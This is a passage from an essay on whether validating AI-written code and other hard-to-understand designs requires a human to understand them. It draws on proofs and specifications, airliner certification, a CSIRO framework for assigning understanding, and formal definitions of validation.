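1. Human programmers make mistakes, and a proof checker is virtually certain to reject an invalid proof.
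2. AI can write a proof along with the code.

Therefore, people can trust AI-written code that comes with a proof without reading it.

Kleppmann would choose AI-written code that has been proved correct over handwritten code. For most software, a proof used to cost more than the bugs did, so it wasn't worth doing. He expects that if AI makes proofs cheap, people will stop looking at AI-written code, just as programmers don't look at the machine code a compiler produces.

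The comparison with compilers omits that a programmer who ignores the machine code can still understand the design by reading the source code. When AI writes the source code as well, people may have only the specification left to read. Kleppmann accepts that the difficulty will then be knowing whether the proved properties are the ones people care about. He thinks AI can help write the specification, and that the risk of losing some of the meaning is manageable. The studies of AI-written specifications suggest this risk is considerable, though newer models do better.

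The conclusion therefore depends on another premise, that the specification covers everything that matters. If it does, a proof is better evidence than a reviewer's opinion. If the specification omits something that matters, the proof still verifies the code, but validation remains to be done.

### Nobody understands a whole airliner

Opponents of the requirement can also argue that engineers have never met it. No single person understands every part of an airliner, yet regulators approve airliners after a long process that includes validation. Opponents can conclude that validation does not require a person who understands the design.

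This depends on taking "a person" to mean a single individual. Several people can share the understanding of an airliner, with one knowing the engines and another the brakes. Zhu and colleagues say a group understands something collectively if its members understand different parts of it, can find and combine what the others know, and can keep doing so as people leave. That sharing broke down with MCAS, as the FAA board that decided on pilot training did not fully know about the system.

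Sharing understanding among a group does not help if nobody understands any part of the design. ACAS X is a better example for those who deny that validation requires understanding, since regulators accepted a table whose individual entries no group of people could fully explain. But its developers understood the method that produced the table, so the example shows only that regulators will accept a design that is partly understood.

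### Deciding who must understand what

Zhu and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, take a middle position. They propose that engineers decide at the start of a project who must understand what, and why. The reason might be to help people choose their goals, find and repair faults, make decisions as a community, or satisfy their curiosity. For each such requirement, the engineers also specify how deep the understanding must go, what help the person may use and, where a test is appropriate, how somebody will check it.

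One position in this dispute is that understanding has to come first only when a decision depends on it. An example is a material for storing energy that has already passed automated tests. Its operators must know its limits and recognise when to call a specialist. Scientists have two rival explanations of why the material wears out, and want to design an experiment to distinguish between them. They can do this while the material is in use, unless new evidence casts doubt on its limits.

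For a hospital door with an AI-written control program, the requirements might look like this:

| Who | What they must understand | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Porters | What the door does when somebody moves slowly, and how to stop it | To protect patients from day to day |
| The hospital's engineer | The assumption that everyone clears the doorway in five seconds | To notice when new beds or wheelchairs make it false |
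| The manufacturer's safety engineer | The greatest speed and force the door can reach, whatever the program does | To limit the harm from an unintended function |
| Whoever maintains the program | How it works, or how to replace it and repeat the checks | To change it safely |

The program's inner workings appear only in the last row, and even there the manufacturer has an alternative. The safety engineer addresses innocuity, the absence of harmful extras, by limiting what the door can physically do.

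Zhu and colleagues tried their approach only on two imaginary cases, which they assessed themselves, so nobody knows yet how well it works. They acknowledge that a company may keep postponing the learning if production always comes first, and recommend making someone responsible for it. A manufacturer in a hurry could also decide that nobody needs to understand the control program. If the requirements are written down, a regulator could see that decision and challenge it.

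### Whether validation fails by definition

Zhu and colleagues leave open whether validation requires understanding the design, in which case a product nobody understands would fail by definition. The usual definitions don't support such a requirement. IEEE and the FDA ask for evidence that a product serves its users and its intended use. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark made a similar distinction for AI, listing verification and validity as separate research problems. They defined verification as proving that a system has the formal properties its designers wanted, and validity as making sure that a system with those properties does nothing unwanted. Neither definition mentions understanding how the system works.

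Defining validation to require understanding the design would have strange results. A drug pump would stop being validated when the last engineer who understood it retired, even though nurses would still use it in the same way. The ST5 antenna would have failed validation no matter how well it performed.

Validating a product means showing that it meets a need, so people must be able to follow the evidence, but they don't have to understand the design. If 299 nurses in a realistic trial all enter the right concentration into a pump, a hospital's managers can understand what this result implies about the error rate without knowing how the pump's program works.

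Understanding the design is better seen as one source of evidence. Evidence can sometimes come from other sources, such as measuring the ST5 antenna or comparing Google's rewritten circuit with the old one.

Sometimes understanding the design is the only remaining source of evidence for validation. Suppose a company wants to use an evolved circuit for an airliner's flight controls. No feasible amount of testing could show that it fails less than once in a billion hours. If there is also no proof, no earlier design to compare it with and no simple backup, an explanation of how the circuit works may be the only further evidence available. Without it, validation would fail for lack of evidence, and the company would have to choose another design or use the circuit in a less demanding application.
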